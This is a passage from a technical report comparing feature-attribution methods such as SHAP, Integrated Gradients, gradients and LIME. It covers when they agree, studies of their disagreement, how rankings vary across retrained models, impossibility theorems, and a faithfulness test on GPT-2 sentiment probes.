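A Shapley value is also an average slope along a diagonal, but the diagonal runs through probabilities instead of feature values. For an image with a black baseline, the halfway point for Integrated Gradients is the whole picture at half brightness, while for SHAP it is an average over pictures where each pixel is equally likely to be black or at its original brightness.

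Sundararajan and Najmi consider the dimmed pictures more realistic than the mixtures, which seems right for photographs. This is less clear for loan applicants, because the straight line may pass through a point halfway between owning a home and not owning one, while SHAP at least uses values that each feature really takes.

### When the methods must agree

Owen's theorem explains why SHAP and Integrated Gradients agreed on the sickness score. The score's formula is multilinear, meaning that no product in it contains the same feature more than once. If each feature of a multilinear function is present with probability one half, the average output equals the output with every feature halfway between its baseline and its value. The same is true of other probabilities and their corresponding points on the diagonal, so the two methods average the same slopes. The firm's spending is also multilinear.

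Sun and Sundararajan prove that the agreement also holds if the function includes any sum of separate curves, one for each feature. For any other smooth function, the two methods disagree for at least some inputs and baselines. They always agree on an additive model such as *x*² + *y*, for example, but not always on *x*²*y*. Even when a function doesn't guarantee agreement, the methods may still agree on particular inputs, for instance when symmetry forces an equal split.

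For a linear model, marginal SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × (input − baseline) all give each feature's weight times the difference between its value and the baseline. The results match if all three methods use the same baseline, or if SHAP averages over a background dataset and the two gradient methods use that dataset's mean as their baseline. Conditional SHAP values can differ from these when features are correlated.

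When features interact, Integrated Gradients with the mean as its baseline can differ from marginal SHAP. Suppose the model is *xy*, the input is (1, 1), and half the background rows are (1, 1) and half are (−1, −1). The output is 1 for every row, so the output at the input equals the background average, and marginal SHAP gives both features 0. The mean of the rows is (0, 0), where the output is 0, so Integrated Gradients from the mean gives each feature 1/2. Because the function is multilinear, the whole disagreement comes from the baseline. Computing Integrated Gradients from each background row and averaging the results, which is what GradientSHAP estimates, would remove it.

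Whether the methods agree also depends on the output scale. Logistic regression is linear in the log-odds, so the three methods give identical attributions for the log-odds, but they can give different attributions for the probability. With a single shared baseline, they still rank the features in the same order, from most positive to most negative. This holds for any model whose output steadily increases with a weighted sum of the features, because a feature that adds more to the sum also adds more to the output, whichever other features are already present.

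With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input also coincide on neural networks that use only rectified linear units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) and have no constant terms. Doubling the input to such a network doubles the output, so the slope is the same all along the line from the baseline to the input. SHAP can still differ, as in the earlier example of savings minus debt, because it also evaluates the model with debt but no savings.

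Most neural networks used in practice meet none of the conditions for SHAP and Integrated Gradients to agree exactly.

### Two reasonable ways to share a total

When SHAP and Integrated Gradients disagree, their mathematical properties don't establish which one is better. Sundararajan and Najmi show that both methods give zero to features the model doesn't use, treat symmetric features alike, add attributions when models are added together, and don't depend on the units in which features are measured. Each method also has a property that the other lacks.

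For SHAP with a single baseline, the extra property is demand monotonicity, which means that if raising a feature can never lower the output, raising it can't lower its attribution either. Integrated Gradients can violate this, for example when the output is the number of pairs that can be made from a pile of gloves, which is the smaller of the left-hand and right-hand counts.

| Gloves (left, right) | Pairs | SHAP (left, right) | Integrated Gradients (left, right) |
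|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| 4, 3 | 3 | 3/2, 3/2 | 0, 3 |

In the first row, which uses the numbers from Sundararajan and colleagues, left-hand gloves are scarce all along the straight line, so Integrated Gradients gives them all the credit. Adding three left-hand gloves makes right-hand gloves scarce, and the attribution for left-hand gloves falls to zero even though there are now more of them and more pairs. But Integrated Gradients identifies which kind of glove limits the number of pairs, and SHAP does not. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, call the choice in this case "somewhat subjective".

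Unlike SHAP, Integrated Gradients satisfies proportionality. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's attribution is proportional to its value. Suppose two factories emit 5 tonnes and 1 tonne of the same pollutant, and the damage is the total cubed, or 216. Integrated Gradients attributes 180 to the larger factory and 36 to the smaller one, while SHAP attributes 170 and 46, which is more damage per tonne for the smaller factory.

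SHAP's attributions also depend on how the emissions are divided into features. If the owner registers the large factory as five one-tonne factories, there are six equal players, and each gets 36. The owner's total rises from 170 to 180 even though the emissions are the same. Integrated Gradients gives the owner 180 either way.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its kind with certain properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have since found counterexamples, and prove four new versions of the uniqueness result. Like SHAP's uniqueness theorem, these show which properties lead to the method, but not that everyone should want those properties.

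### Why gradients fail on tree ensembles

Because a decision tree's output is flat between its splits, the derivative is zero everywhere except at the splits, where it doesn't exist.

The earlier tree returns a risk of 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough and 0 for everyone else. If a fever means a temperature above 38 °C, a tiny change in temperature doesn't change the risk for a patient at 39.5 °C with a cough, so the gradient is zero. SmoothGrad also gives zero because it averages gradients that are all zero. Integrated Gradients gives zero to both features too, even though the risk is 80 points higher than for a healthy patient. Completeness would require the attributions to add up to those 80 points, but its proof assumes a model without jumps. SHAP with the healthy patient as its baseline gives 40 to each feature.

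A forest of a thousand trees has smaller and more frequent jumps, but its output is still flat between them. A neural network can have the same problem if the analyst tries to explain its final decision. Stiller and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients gives zero attributions for thresholded outputs, such as approve or refuse. The analyst has to explain the score behind the decision instead.

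*TreeGrad-Ranker* describes a fast way to compute gradients of the multilinear extension for decision trees. These gradients measure how the average output changes with the probability that a feature is present, not with the feature's value.

Many medical studies use SHAP to explain random forests or boosted trees, so researchers can't check the results by applying an ordinary gradient-based method to the same model. They could train a neural network on the same data and apply Integrated Gradients to it, but any disagreement might come from differences between the models rather than between the attribution methods. LIME or another perturbation-based method would be a fairer check.

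### Properties and running time

| | Marginal SHAP | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × (input − baseline) | Gradient, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Completeness | Yes | Yes, if the output has no jumps | Only in special cases, such as linear models | No |
| Gives zero to features the model doesn't use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unaffected by a feature's units | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
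| Useful for tree ensembles | Yes | No | No | No |
| Where it examines the model | Mixtures of input and baseline | Straight line between them | The input | The input, or noisy copies of it |

The SHAP entries refer to exact values, which some estimators only approximate. Completeness is a limited advantage. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can make attributions worse at predicting how the model responds to changes near the input.

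Gradient-based methods are usually much faster than SHAP. Sundararajan and colleagues note that following a single order of features for a 100 × 100 image takes 10,000 runs of the network, far more than the 20 to 300 points that Integrated Gradients usually needs. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) timed several methods on small networks with 20 features. Explaining one test set took about 0.01 seconds with Gradient × Input, 2 seconds with Integrated Gradients and 33 seconds with DeepSHAP. The settings probably explain part of the gap between the last two, since DeepSHAP used 200 background rows while Integrated Gradients used one baseline and 50 points.

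## How often SHAP agrees with other attribution methods

SHAP and other attribution methods are guaranteed to give the same attributions only under conditions that real models rarely meet, so researchers have to measure how closely the methods agree. The results range from near-complete agreement to almost none, depending on the methods, the data and the measure of agreement.

The best-known measurements come from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), who named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed data scientists about what counts as disagreement, used the answers to define six measures, and applied these to six attribution methods. They then asked people to choose between conflicting attributions.

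### What data scientists count as disagreement

The 25 interviewees worked at three US companies in technology and financial services. Twenty-two said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By contrast, most of the medical researchers described earlier who used SHAP had no second set of attributions. Krishna and colleagues recruited through the companies' explainable machine learning groups, so their interviewees probably knew the methods better than most users do.

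All but one interviewee thought the numbers from different methods can't be compared directly. They look at which features rank highest (21 people), whether each top feature raises or lowers the prediction (19), and the order of the top features (18). Sixteen also check the order of particular features, such as whether salary matters more than credit score. One person described a loan refusal in which one method showed a past bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

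### Six measures of agreement

The table applies the six measures to the credit-card refusal from the start of this report, where the rankings from SHAP and the invented second method had a ρ of 0.6. The first four measures use only the top *k* features (here *k* = 3), and the other two use all five. The example assumes that every feature raises the risk under both methods.

| Measure | What it counts | Value |
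|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top *k* features that appear in both lists | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's ρ over a chosen set of features | 0.6 |
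| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 0.7 |

Both methods put credit history and 12-month inquiries in the top two, but in opposite orders, so rank agreement is 0. Krishna and colleagues also tried a softer version that gives partial credit for nearby positions, and the score here is 0.44. They found somewhat less disagreement with measures of this kind.

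The measures also have different chance levels. If two methods ranked seven features at random, their top fives would share 71% of their features on average, and never less than 60%, because each list leaves out only two features. But on average only 14% of the top-five positions would hold the same feature in both lists. Krishna and colleagues treat feature agreement below 75%, or a rank correlation below 0.5, as non-trivial disagreement. For a top five out of seven, the 75% threshold is only slightly above the 71% expected by chance.

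### Results on tables, text and images

The six methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. For the methods whose results depend on the number of samples, Krishna and colleagues either increased that number until the attributions stopped changing much or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. Sampling error should therefore explain little of the disagreement.

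Krishna and colleagues' main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The data cover 4,937 defendants and seven features, including age, race and number of prior crimes. They trained several models to predict whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as high or low risk, and compared the attribution methods on each model.

On the neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. The two methods in each of these pairs therefore sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders, although their average correlation across all defendants may still have been positive.

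On average, methods that measure similar quantities agreed more. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which both measure sensitivity close to the input, agreed strongly. So did Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, which both measure contributions relative to a baseline. Agreement between a sensitivity method and a contribution method was consistently weaker.

Rank agreement was lower on German Credit, a table of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, possibly because more features can be ordered in more ways. However, disagreement didn't grow dramatically when Krishna and colleagues added tables with up to 128 features. LIME and KernelSHAP did correlate much less with the other methods on the largest table.

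The methods disagreed about as much on the neural networks as on logistic regression, or more. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so each method makes different errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because logistic regression is linear in the log-odds and the methods still disagree on it. That disagreement must have other causes, such as different baselines, different output scales, or some methods reporting a slope and others a contribution.

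The text experiment used a neural network that sorts news sentences into four topics, with each word as a feature. It compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, though this measure counts a word only when both methods give it the same rank. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.273, and KernelSHAP's was 0.113.

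Four of the five methods compared with KernelSHAP use gradients, and the gradient-based methods agreed better with each other. KernelSHAP's average agreement therefore mostly measures how closely it resembles those methods, and its low average doesn't show that it was less accurate.

On photographs, KernelSHAP and LIME agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Their features were regions of each photograph, taken from existing outlines of the objects in it. A photograph usually contains only a few objects, so the 100 altered copies each method used could cover most combinations of regions.

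The gradient-based methods attributed to individual pixels instead. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, and other pairs also disagreed strongly. These results show that agreement can depend heavily on what counts as a feature. Krishna and colleagues didn't compare KernelSHAP with any gradient-based method on images, so the results can't show whether the two families agree there.

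Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues as finding a median rank correlation below 0.5 across methods and tasks. Krishna and colleagues don't report such a median in their text, but they do use 0.5 as the threshold for non-trivial disagreement.

### How people choose between conflicting attributions

In the last part of the study, 25 people (13 academic researchers and 12 from industry) compared pairs of attributions for the COMPAS neural network. About half had also taken part in the interviews. Krishna and colleagues chose cases with high disagreement, so the responses show how people handle conflicts but don't measure how often conflicts occur.

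Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input in only 7.0%. The preference for KernelSHAP was stronger in industry (80%) than among academics (60%). Of the reasons given for choosing it, 36% were that SHAP is better for tabular data, 25% that it was more familiar, and 14% that it is a better algorithm overall. One participant favored it for tables because it is "more commonly used" there. This fits the earlier guess that habit explains part of SHAP's popularity, though the sample is small.

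Hardly any of these reasons concern the prediction the participant was looking at. Across all six methods, about a third of participants' explanations for their choices did refer to the attributions shown, usually because one set matched the participant's intuition better. Judging attributions by intuition is risky because if a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as race, the accurate attributions may look wrong.

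In 38% of cases, participants answered "it depends". Some wanted more information or an expert's opinion. One said the choice depends on whether the user wants a comparison with a baseline person or a description of the model's local behaviour, which is probably the best answer.

Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of participants use ad hoc rules or don't know how to resolve disagreements in their own work. That is 12 of the 14 people who said they encounter disagreements. The other two said they would measure how faithful each method is to the model.

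### Newer comparisons

Two later comparisons found much higher agreement, but both ranked features by totals or averages across predictions instead of comparing one prediction at a time.

*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) separates a model's output into the effect of each feature alone and the effects of features acting together. It ranks features by the size of their individual effects and compares this ranking with the global rankings from TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP. The lowest rank correlation was 0.76, for TreeSHAP on a bicycle-rental dataset. SHAP includes a share of every joint effect, while the ranking by individual effects leaves joint effects out, so the joint effects didn't change the overall order much in these models.

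Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, studied a neural network that finds brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings with many channels, such as breathing, pulse and muscle activity. When they added up each channel's positive attributions over time, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP ranked the channels almost identically (ρ = 0.93).

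They also took one randomly chosen disruption and checked whether the two methods highlighted the same moments within each channel. The correlation was weak for most channels and moderate only for abdominal breathing. A sleep specialist would therefore get much the same answer from either method about which signals the network uses, but might get different answers about when a signal mattered.

This comparison is an easy test for SHAP because both methods pass information backwards through the network, and Kraft and colleagues gave them the same random-noise baselines. The agreement of 0.93 between the two methods doesn't show that KernelSHAP, which is perturbation-based, would agree with either.

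### Whether the methods answer different questions

One objection to all these measurements is that they compare methods that calculate different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods disagree, the question of which is correct is usually "ill-posed", because each result depends on choices such as the value function, the baseline, the path and how inputs are altered. If two methods differ in these choices, we may learn nothing about the model from their disagreement.

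*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) supports part of this objection. It introduced the framework described earlier, in which each of eight methods fits a simpler function to the model in a neighbourhood, meaning some region around the input.

For the model *f*(*x*) = *x*² at *x* = 1, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 2, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give an attribution of 1. The gradient is the slope of the tangent at *x* = 1, and the attribution equals the slope of the straight line from the model's output at the baseline to its output at *x* = 1.

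| | Model | Line with slope 2 | Line with slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at *x* = 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Output at *x* = 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The gradient's line is much better for a small change, and the other line is exactly right at the baseline, but no single line does well in both places. Han and colleagues prove this more generally in a "no free lunch" theorem, showing that no method can be the best approximation in every neighbourhood. They advise users to decide which neighbourhood they care about and pick the method most faithful to the model there. A refused applicant who wants to know how they differ from an approved one cares about a large change, while an applicant who can only pay off a small debt cares about a small change.

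The COMPAS results fit this account well, since methods that measure similar things agreed most. The pixel results fit it less well, because even the gradient-based methods that agreed on COMPAS disagreed strongly on pixels.

If methods share enough of their assumptions, disagreement between them can also reveal something about the model. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) compare SHAP with two other perturbation-based methods, partial dependence and permutation importance, using the same background data for all three. Partial dependence fixes one feature, takes the others from background rows and averages the output. Permutation importance, in the version they use, replaces one feature with background values and measures how far the output moves. They prove that the three methods can disagree only if the model contains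 interactions between features.

In their example, the model returns *x*₀ if *x*₁ is at least 0, and *x*₂ otherwise. Each feature is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so the average output is 0. For the input *x*₀ = 0.8, *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = −0.4, the output is 0.8, and the attributions are:

| Method | *x*₀ | *x*₁ | *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
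| SHAP | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Permutation importance | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

Partial dependence leaves out joint effects, SHAP splits them evenly among the features involved, and permutation importance counts them in full for each of those features. An analyst who used only partial dependence would conclude that *x*₁ doesn't matter, even though it decides which of the other two features the model uses. If the analyst looks only at inputs with positive *x*₁ and uses background data from the same group, the model's output is *x*₀ and the three methods agree.

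Laberge and colleagues conclude that these methods are trustworthy only when they agree. That seems too strict, since it is reasonable to split a joint effect evenly between features. But their result makes disagreement a useful warning that features interact. The result doesn't extend to the plain gradient, which can rank features differently from SHAP even in a linear model.

The objection is also little help to a person who sees only a ranking. A refused applicant who reads a list headed "most important features" isn't told about a value function or a neighbourhood, and can't tell that another method would have put a different feature first. Even if both lists are correct, the lender has decided what the applicant learns by choosing the method. The data scientists interviewed already accepted that the numbers would differ, but still expected the methods to agree on which features matter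 most.

### How SHAP rankings vary between models

A SHAP ranking can also change from one model to another. This matters because a bank or hospital could usually have trained several models that perform about equally well.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, using three random seeds. The study then compared SHAP values between pairs of models in cases where all five models made the same yes-or-no prediction. The two models' feature rankings had a rank correlation (ρ) below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, and at least one of their top three features differed in 76.8%.

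Two tree ensembles had an average ρ of 0.676, compared with 0.415 for a tree ensemble and a logistic regression. For COMPAS defendants whom both models rated as high risk, the main factor was prior convictions in XGBoost and age in logistic regression. On an income dataset, sex was among the leading features for logistic regression but not for XGBoost, so an auditor looking for sex discrimination could reach a different conclusion about each model.

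These differences may correctly reflect two models reaching the same answer in different ways. The models also had to agree only on the yes-or-no answer, so one could predict a 55% risk for a defendant and the other 95%. SHAP would then divide a different total among the features for each model.

The gap between trees and logistic regression may also come partly from the software. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so every comparison between the two changed the estimator as well as the model. When he repeated the test on five datasets with LIME, the gap in average ρ shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. He attributes this to LIME's linear approximations, which he says make different models look more alike, but using one estimator for all the models could be another reason.

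His controlled experiment is weak evidence for his conclusion that retraining explains none of the disagreement, because the XGBoost models he compared with each other were probably identical. On the same training data, XGBoost models with different seeds had a ρ of exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression had 0.369. XGBoost uses its seed only when it samples rows or features at random, which it doesn't do by default, and he used default settings.

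Other work also finds that SHAP rankings depend on the type of model. *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) compares global SHAP rankings for three models trained on the same features. In one set of tests, the rank correlation was 0.58 to 0.83 between the two tree ensembles, but only 0.18 to 0.24 between either of them and a neural network.

Rankings are more stable when a few features dominate. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, simulated data in which two of ten features had by far the largest effects. SHAP ranked the same two features highest for a decision tree, an XGBoost model and a neural network, even though the models had different accuracies (89%, 94% and 96%).

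SHAP rankings are least reliable when features are correlated. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trained 50 XGBoost models on measurements of 569 breast tumours and ranked the 30 features by average absolute SHAP value. Two of these features, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei, have a correlation of 0.98. Their order changed in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the 50% expected if the order were random.

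Each of those models also had a different split between training and test data, which added to the variation. Of the 435 pairs of features, 37% changed order more than 10% of the time. When Caraker and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed only the seed, with random sampling switched on, that share fell to 23%.

Correlated features can keep a stable ranking when one is clearly more important than the other. Average area and the average number of indentations in the nuclei's outlines have a correlation of 0.82, but their order changed only 2% of the time. For the same reason, Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs in loan data from Lending Club. In a survey of 77 public datasets, though, 68% had at least one correlated pair that changed order more than 10% of the time.

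They also checked whether noise in SHAP could be the cause, but most of the variation came from the models. Among 20 neural networks explained with KernelSHAP, 87% of feature pairs were unstable. When they explained a single network 20 times with different background samples, only 11% were unstable, and the order of perimeter and area never changed.

Permutation importance was also unstable, for 91% of pairs compared with 41% for TreeSHAP in the same test. Caraker and colleagues point out that 97% of the pairs that were unstable under SHAP were also unstable under permutation importance, but this is only slightly more than the 91% expected by chance. The correlation of 0.46 between the two methods' instability rates across pairs is better evidence that they tend to be unstable on the same pairs.

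They also prove that when equally good models rely on correlated features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and free of ties. A ranking that is faithful to both models has to change between them, and one that stays the same is wrong about one of them unless it reports a tie. The result applies to any attribution method.

Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, that had a correlation of 0.7 with each other. They then trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43.2% had a different top reason for refusal depending on which model the lender used. Because the applications were simulated, the share could be quite different for a real lender.

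One remedy for unstable SHAP rankings is to average SHAP values over many retrained models and report features as tied when their averages are too close to rank. For two tumour measurements, averages over 25 models still changed order in 30% of comparisons, so a stable ranking may need more models than that. Averaging suits a researcher who wants to know which measurements tend to predict cancer. It is less suitable for a lender, who has to explain why one particular model refused an applicant.

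## Whether attributions predict what the model does

The disagreements that Krishna and colleagues measured don't show which attribution method is faithful to the model. To find out, researchers have to check attributions against something else, such as the model's response to a changed input or an answer they planted in the data.

People often read attributions as predictions. An applicant who sees a large attribution for recent inquiries may expect the risk score to fall with fewer inquiries. A hospital that sees an attribution of zero for a watermark on an X-ray may conclude that its model ignores watermarks. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't guarantee that either conclusion is right.

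### What the impossibility theorem says

The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that no rule for reading SHAP attributions can guarantee better results than random guessing about whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases near a particular input. Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "rises" at random 70% of the time will be right for 70% of rising models and 30% of falling ones, and these two rates add up to 100%. No rule that uses only the attributions can guarantee a higher total. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours near the input, such as "changes" and "stays flat".

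Three models, each with one feature, show why. In each, the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and the output continues in the same direction just past the input.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*(*x*) = *x* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rises to 2 at *x* = 0.5, then falls | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Falls to 0.5 at *x* = 0.5, then rises | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With one feature, completeness means the attribution is the difference between the two outputs. The first two models therefore get the same attribution, although increasing *x* raises the output of one and lowers that of the other. The first and third models are identical from 0.5 upwards, but one attribution is 1 and the other is 0.

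The proof extends this trick to many features. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both by bending the function somewhere between the input and the baseline. Some of the baseline data must lie outside the region of interest, and the class of models must be flexible enough to bend this way, which includes neural networks but not linear models. The theorem as written doesn't cover tree ensembles, because their output moves in steps. But the same trick works for them, since the next step past the input can go up or down without changing the output at the input or the baseline.

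The theorem concerns what a user can learn from attribution methods that satisfy its two properties, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### Small changes and worst cases

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete and doesn't use a baseline. It is the last column in the table. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to tell whether a model is sensitive to a feature, if the change in the feature is small enough. How small the change must be depends on the model, because a function can be flat at the input and rise steeply just beyond it. The guarantee doesn't cover large changes, such as going from six recent inquiries to two.

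The theorem is also about the worst case. The guaranteed rates are for the least favourable models in the class, so a single misleading pair is enough to prove it. It doesn't show how often the models people actually train are misleading.

Bilodeau and colleagues also study the models *f*(*x*) = *axⁿ* − *x* at *x* = 1, where *a* is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They prove that, for suitable baselines, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in 25–50% of these models. For example, when *n* = 2, *a* = 1 and the baseline is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, the output at *x* = 1 is 0 and the average output over the baseline is 0.64. The attribution is therefore −0.64, although the slope at *x* = 1 is +1.

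With this baseline, the signs differ whenever *a* is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens for 31% of models. Someone who always answered "falls" without looking at the attribution would also be wrong about 31% of the time, because most models in this family have a negative slope at *x* = 1.

### Trained networks near an input

Training might still produce networks for which attributions are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess, protein location and abalone age) and three sets of small images. They trained ten networks on each dataset, picked 20 test inputs, and moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range.

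One task was to use a rule based on the attribution to predict whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering the feature would. The other was to use the rule to identify the features to which the output was unusually sensitive, meaning that the output varied more than it did for 80% of a comparison set.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some, but not all, of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing. Integrated Gradients usually did worse with a baseline of average feature values than with one of minimum values, and a user could not have known from the attributions which to choose.

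These experiments are a few years old and the networks were small. The image result may also have little bearing on attribution maps as people use them, since the researchers changed single pixels, which rarely matter much on their own. The results for tables are more worrying because people do read SHAP values as advice about single features. They show that SHAP values are a poor guide to the effects of small changes, not that SHAP divides the gap between prediction and baseline incorrectly.

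To find out how a model responds to a change, one can make the change and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs are enough if the output can't change faster than the feature does. By their formula, trying five random values of one feature gives a 92% chance of revealing a model whose output moves by at least 0.01 somewhere within a range of 0.05. The number of runs needed grows very quickly when several features may matter together. For ten pixels of a watermark, it takes about 20,000 runs to get a better than 90% chance.

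### A test inside a language model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared attributions with changes made inside GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts such a list into many components, only a few of which are active at once, and can convert them back with some error. Researchers use these components because many seem to stand for a single recognisable concept.

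The autoencoder in this study had 32,768 components for layer 7 of GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the components at a sentence's last token whether a film review was positive or negative. A logistic regression was right 76% of the time, and a neural network that used only 116 of the components was right 74% of the time. The probe was the model that SHAP explained, and the components were its features.

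They then measured what each of the 116 components does in GPT-2 itself. They increased one component at the last token, let GPT-2 continue from the altered numbers, and recorded how much its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. The table gives rank correlations for the neural-network probe, using attributions averaged over 2,000 sentences. SHAP here means DeepSHAP.

| Rank correlation with | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × (input − baseline) |
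|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.62 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Size of the effect in GPT-2 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Direction of the effect in GPT-2 | −0.16 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

The methods' scores correlated much more strongly with each other than with the measured effects. After correction for the number of tests, only the two correlations of 0.28 with effect size were statistically significant, and none of the correlations with direction were. A researcher who took the correlation of 0.62 between SHAP and Integrated Gradients as confirmation would have been wrongly reassured about what the components do in GPT-2.

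However, this test compared attributions for the probe with effects measured in GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed did this deliberately, to find out whether the components matter to the language model. But a probe can rely on a component that GPT-2 hardly uses when choosing between "wonderful" and "awful", so even a perfectly faithful explanation of the probe could get a low score.

The result for direction is also weak because a component's SHAP values are positive for some sentences and negative for others, so they largely cancel out when averaged over sentences like those in the background data. What remains mostly reflects chance differences between the 2,000 sentences and the 100 background sentences, so the signs of the averages mean little. For the logistic regression, the probe's weights, which are its gradients, had a correlation of 0.41 with direction, while SHAP's was −0.05. A weight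 describes the effect of increasing a component, which is what the researchers did.

Averaging doesn't explain all of the poor results. Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested 100 single sentences, switching off one component at a time. Among the components active in each sentence, the neural-network probe's SHAP values for that sentence had an average correlation of only 0.08 with the size of the effects and 0.09 with their direction.

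#### Added and deleted words

In another test, the researchers edited the sentences themselves, so they knew what had caused any change in GPT-2's preference. They either added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only emotional word. The preference moved in the expected direction in 70% of the additions and 77% of the deletions. They then checked whether SHAP ranked the components that the edit had changed above randomly chosen others. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a changed component ranks above an unchanged one, so guessing gets 0.5.

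SHAP scored 0.79 for added words and 0.52 for deleted ones. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many components, which makes them hard to detect. Position may also matter, because they read the components at the last token, and the added clause always came at the end, while a deleted word could be anywhere.

The 0.79 is also weaker evidence than it seems that SHAP explains single predictions. SHAP values averaged over all sentences also scored 0.79, even though they are the same for every sentence. Much of the success may come from identifying which components generally carry sentiment.

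The study covers one small model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task. When the researchers repeated the main test with random sets of 20 components, no correlation survived the correction for multiple tests. The study is good evidence that attribution methods can agree with each other and still predict a model's behavior poorly, but it is not a reliable estimate of how poorly SHAP predicts behavior in general.

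### Tests with planted answers

Researchers can also generate data from a formula, so they know in advance which features matter. Katakam did this with three classification tasks, each with 20 features, of which 14 or 15 were pure noise. He trained neural networks on the data and compared each attribution method's ranking of the features with the ranking implied by the formula. He also proposed a new method, AGOP-IxG. It works like Gradient × (input − baseline), but first filters the gradient to keep the directions in which the network's output varies most over the training data.

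| Method | Linear task, ρ | Nonlinear task, ρ | Interaction task, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| SHAP (DeepSHAP) | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

SHAP ranked the features better than the two standard gradient-based methods on all three tasks. LIME did well when the formula was linear and badly when features interacted.

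The correlations look low partly because ρ penalizes a method for ranking features whose true attributions are tied. In the linear task, the 15 noise features all have a true attribution of zero, so a method that gives them even slightly different attributions can't score above 0.76, however well it ranks the other five. AGOP-IxG was therefore close to the maximum. The maximum is lower on the other two tasks because the formula for each class uses only two to four features.

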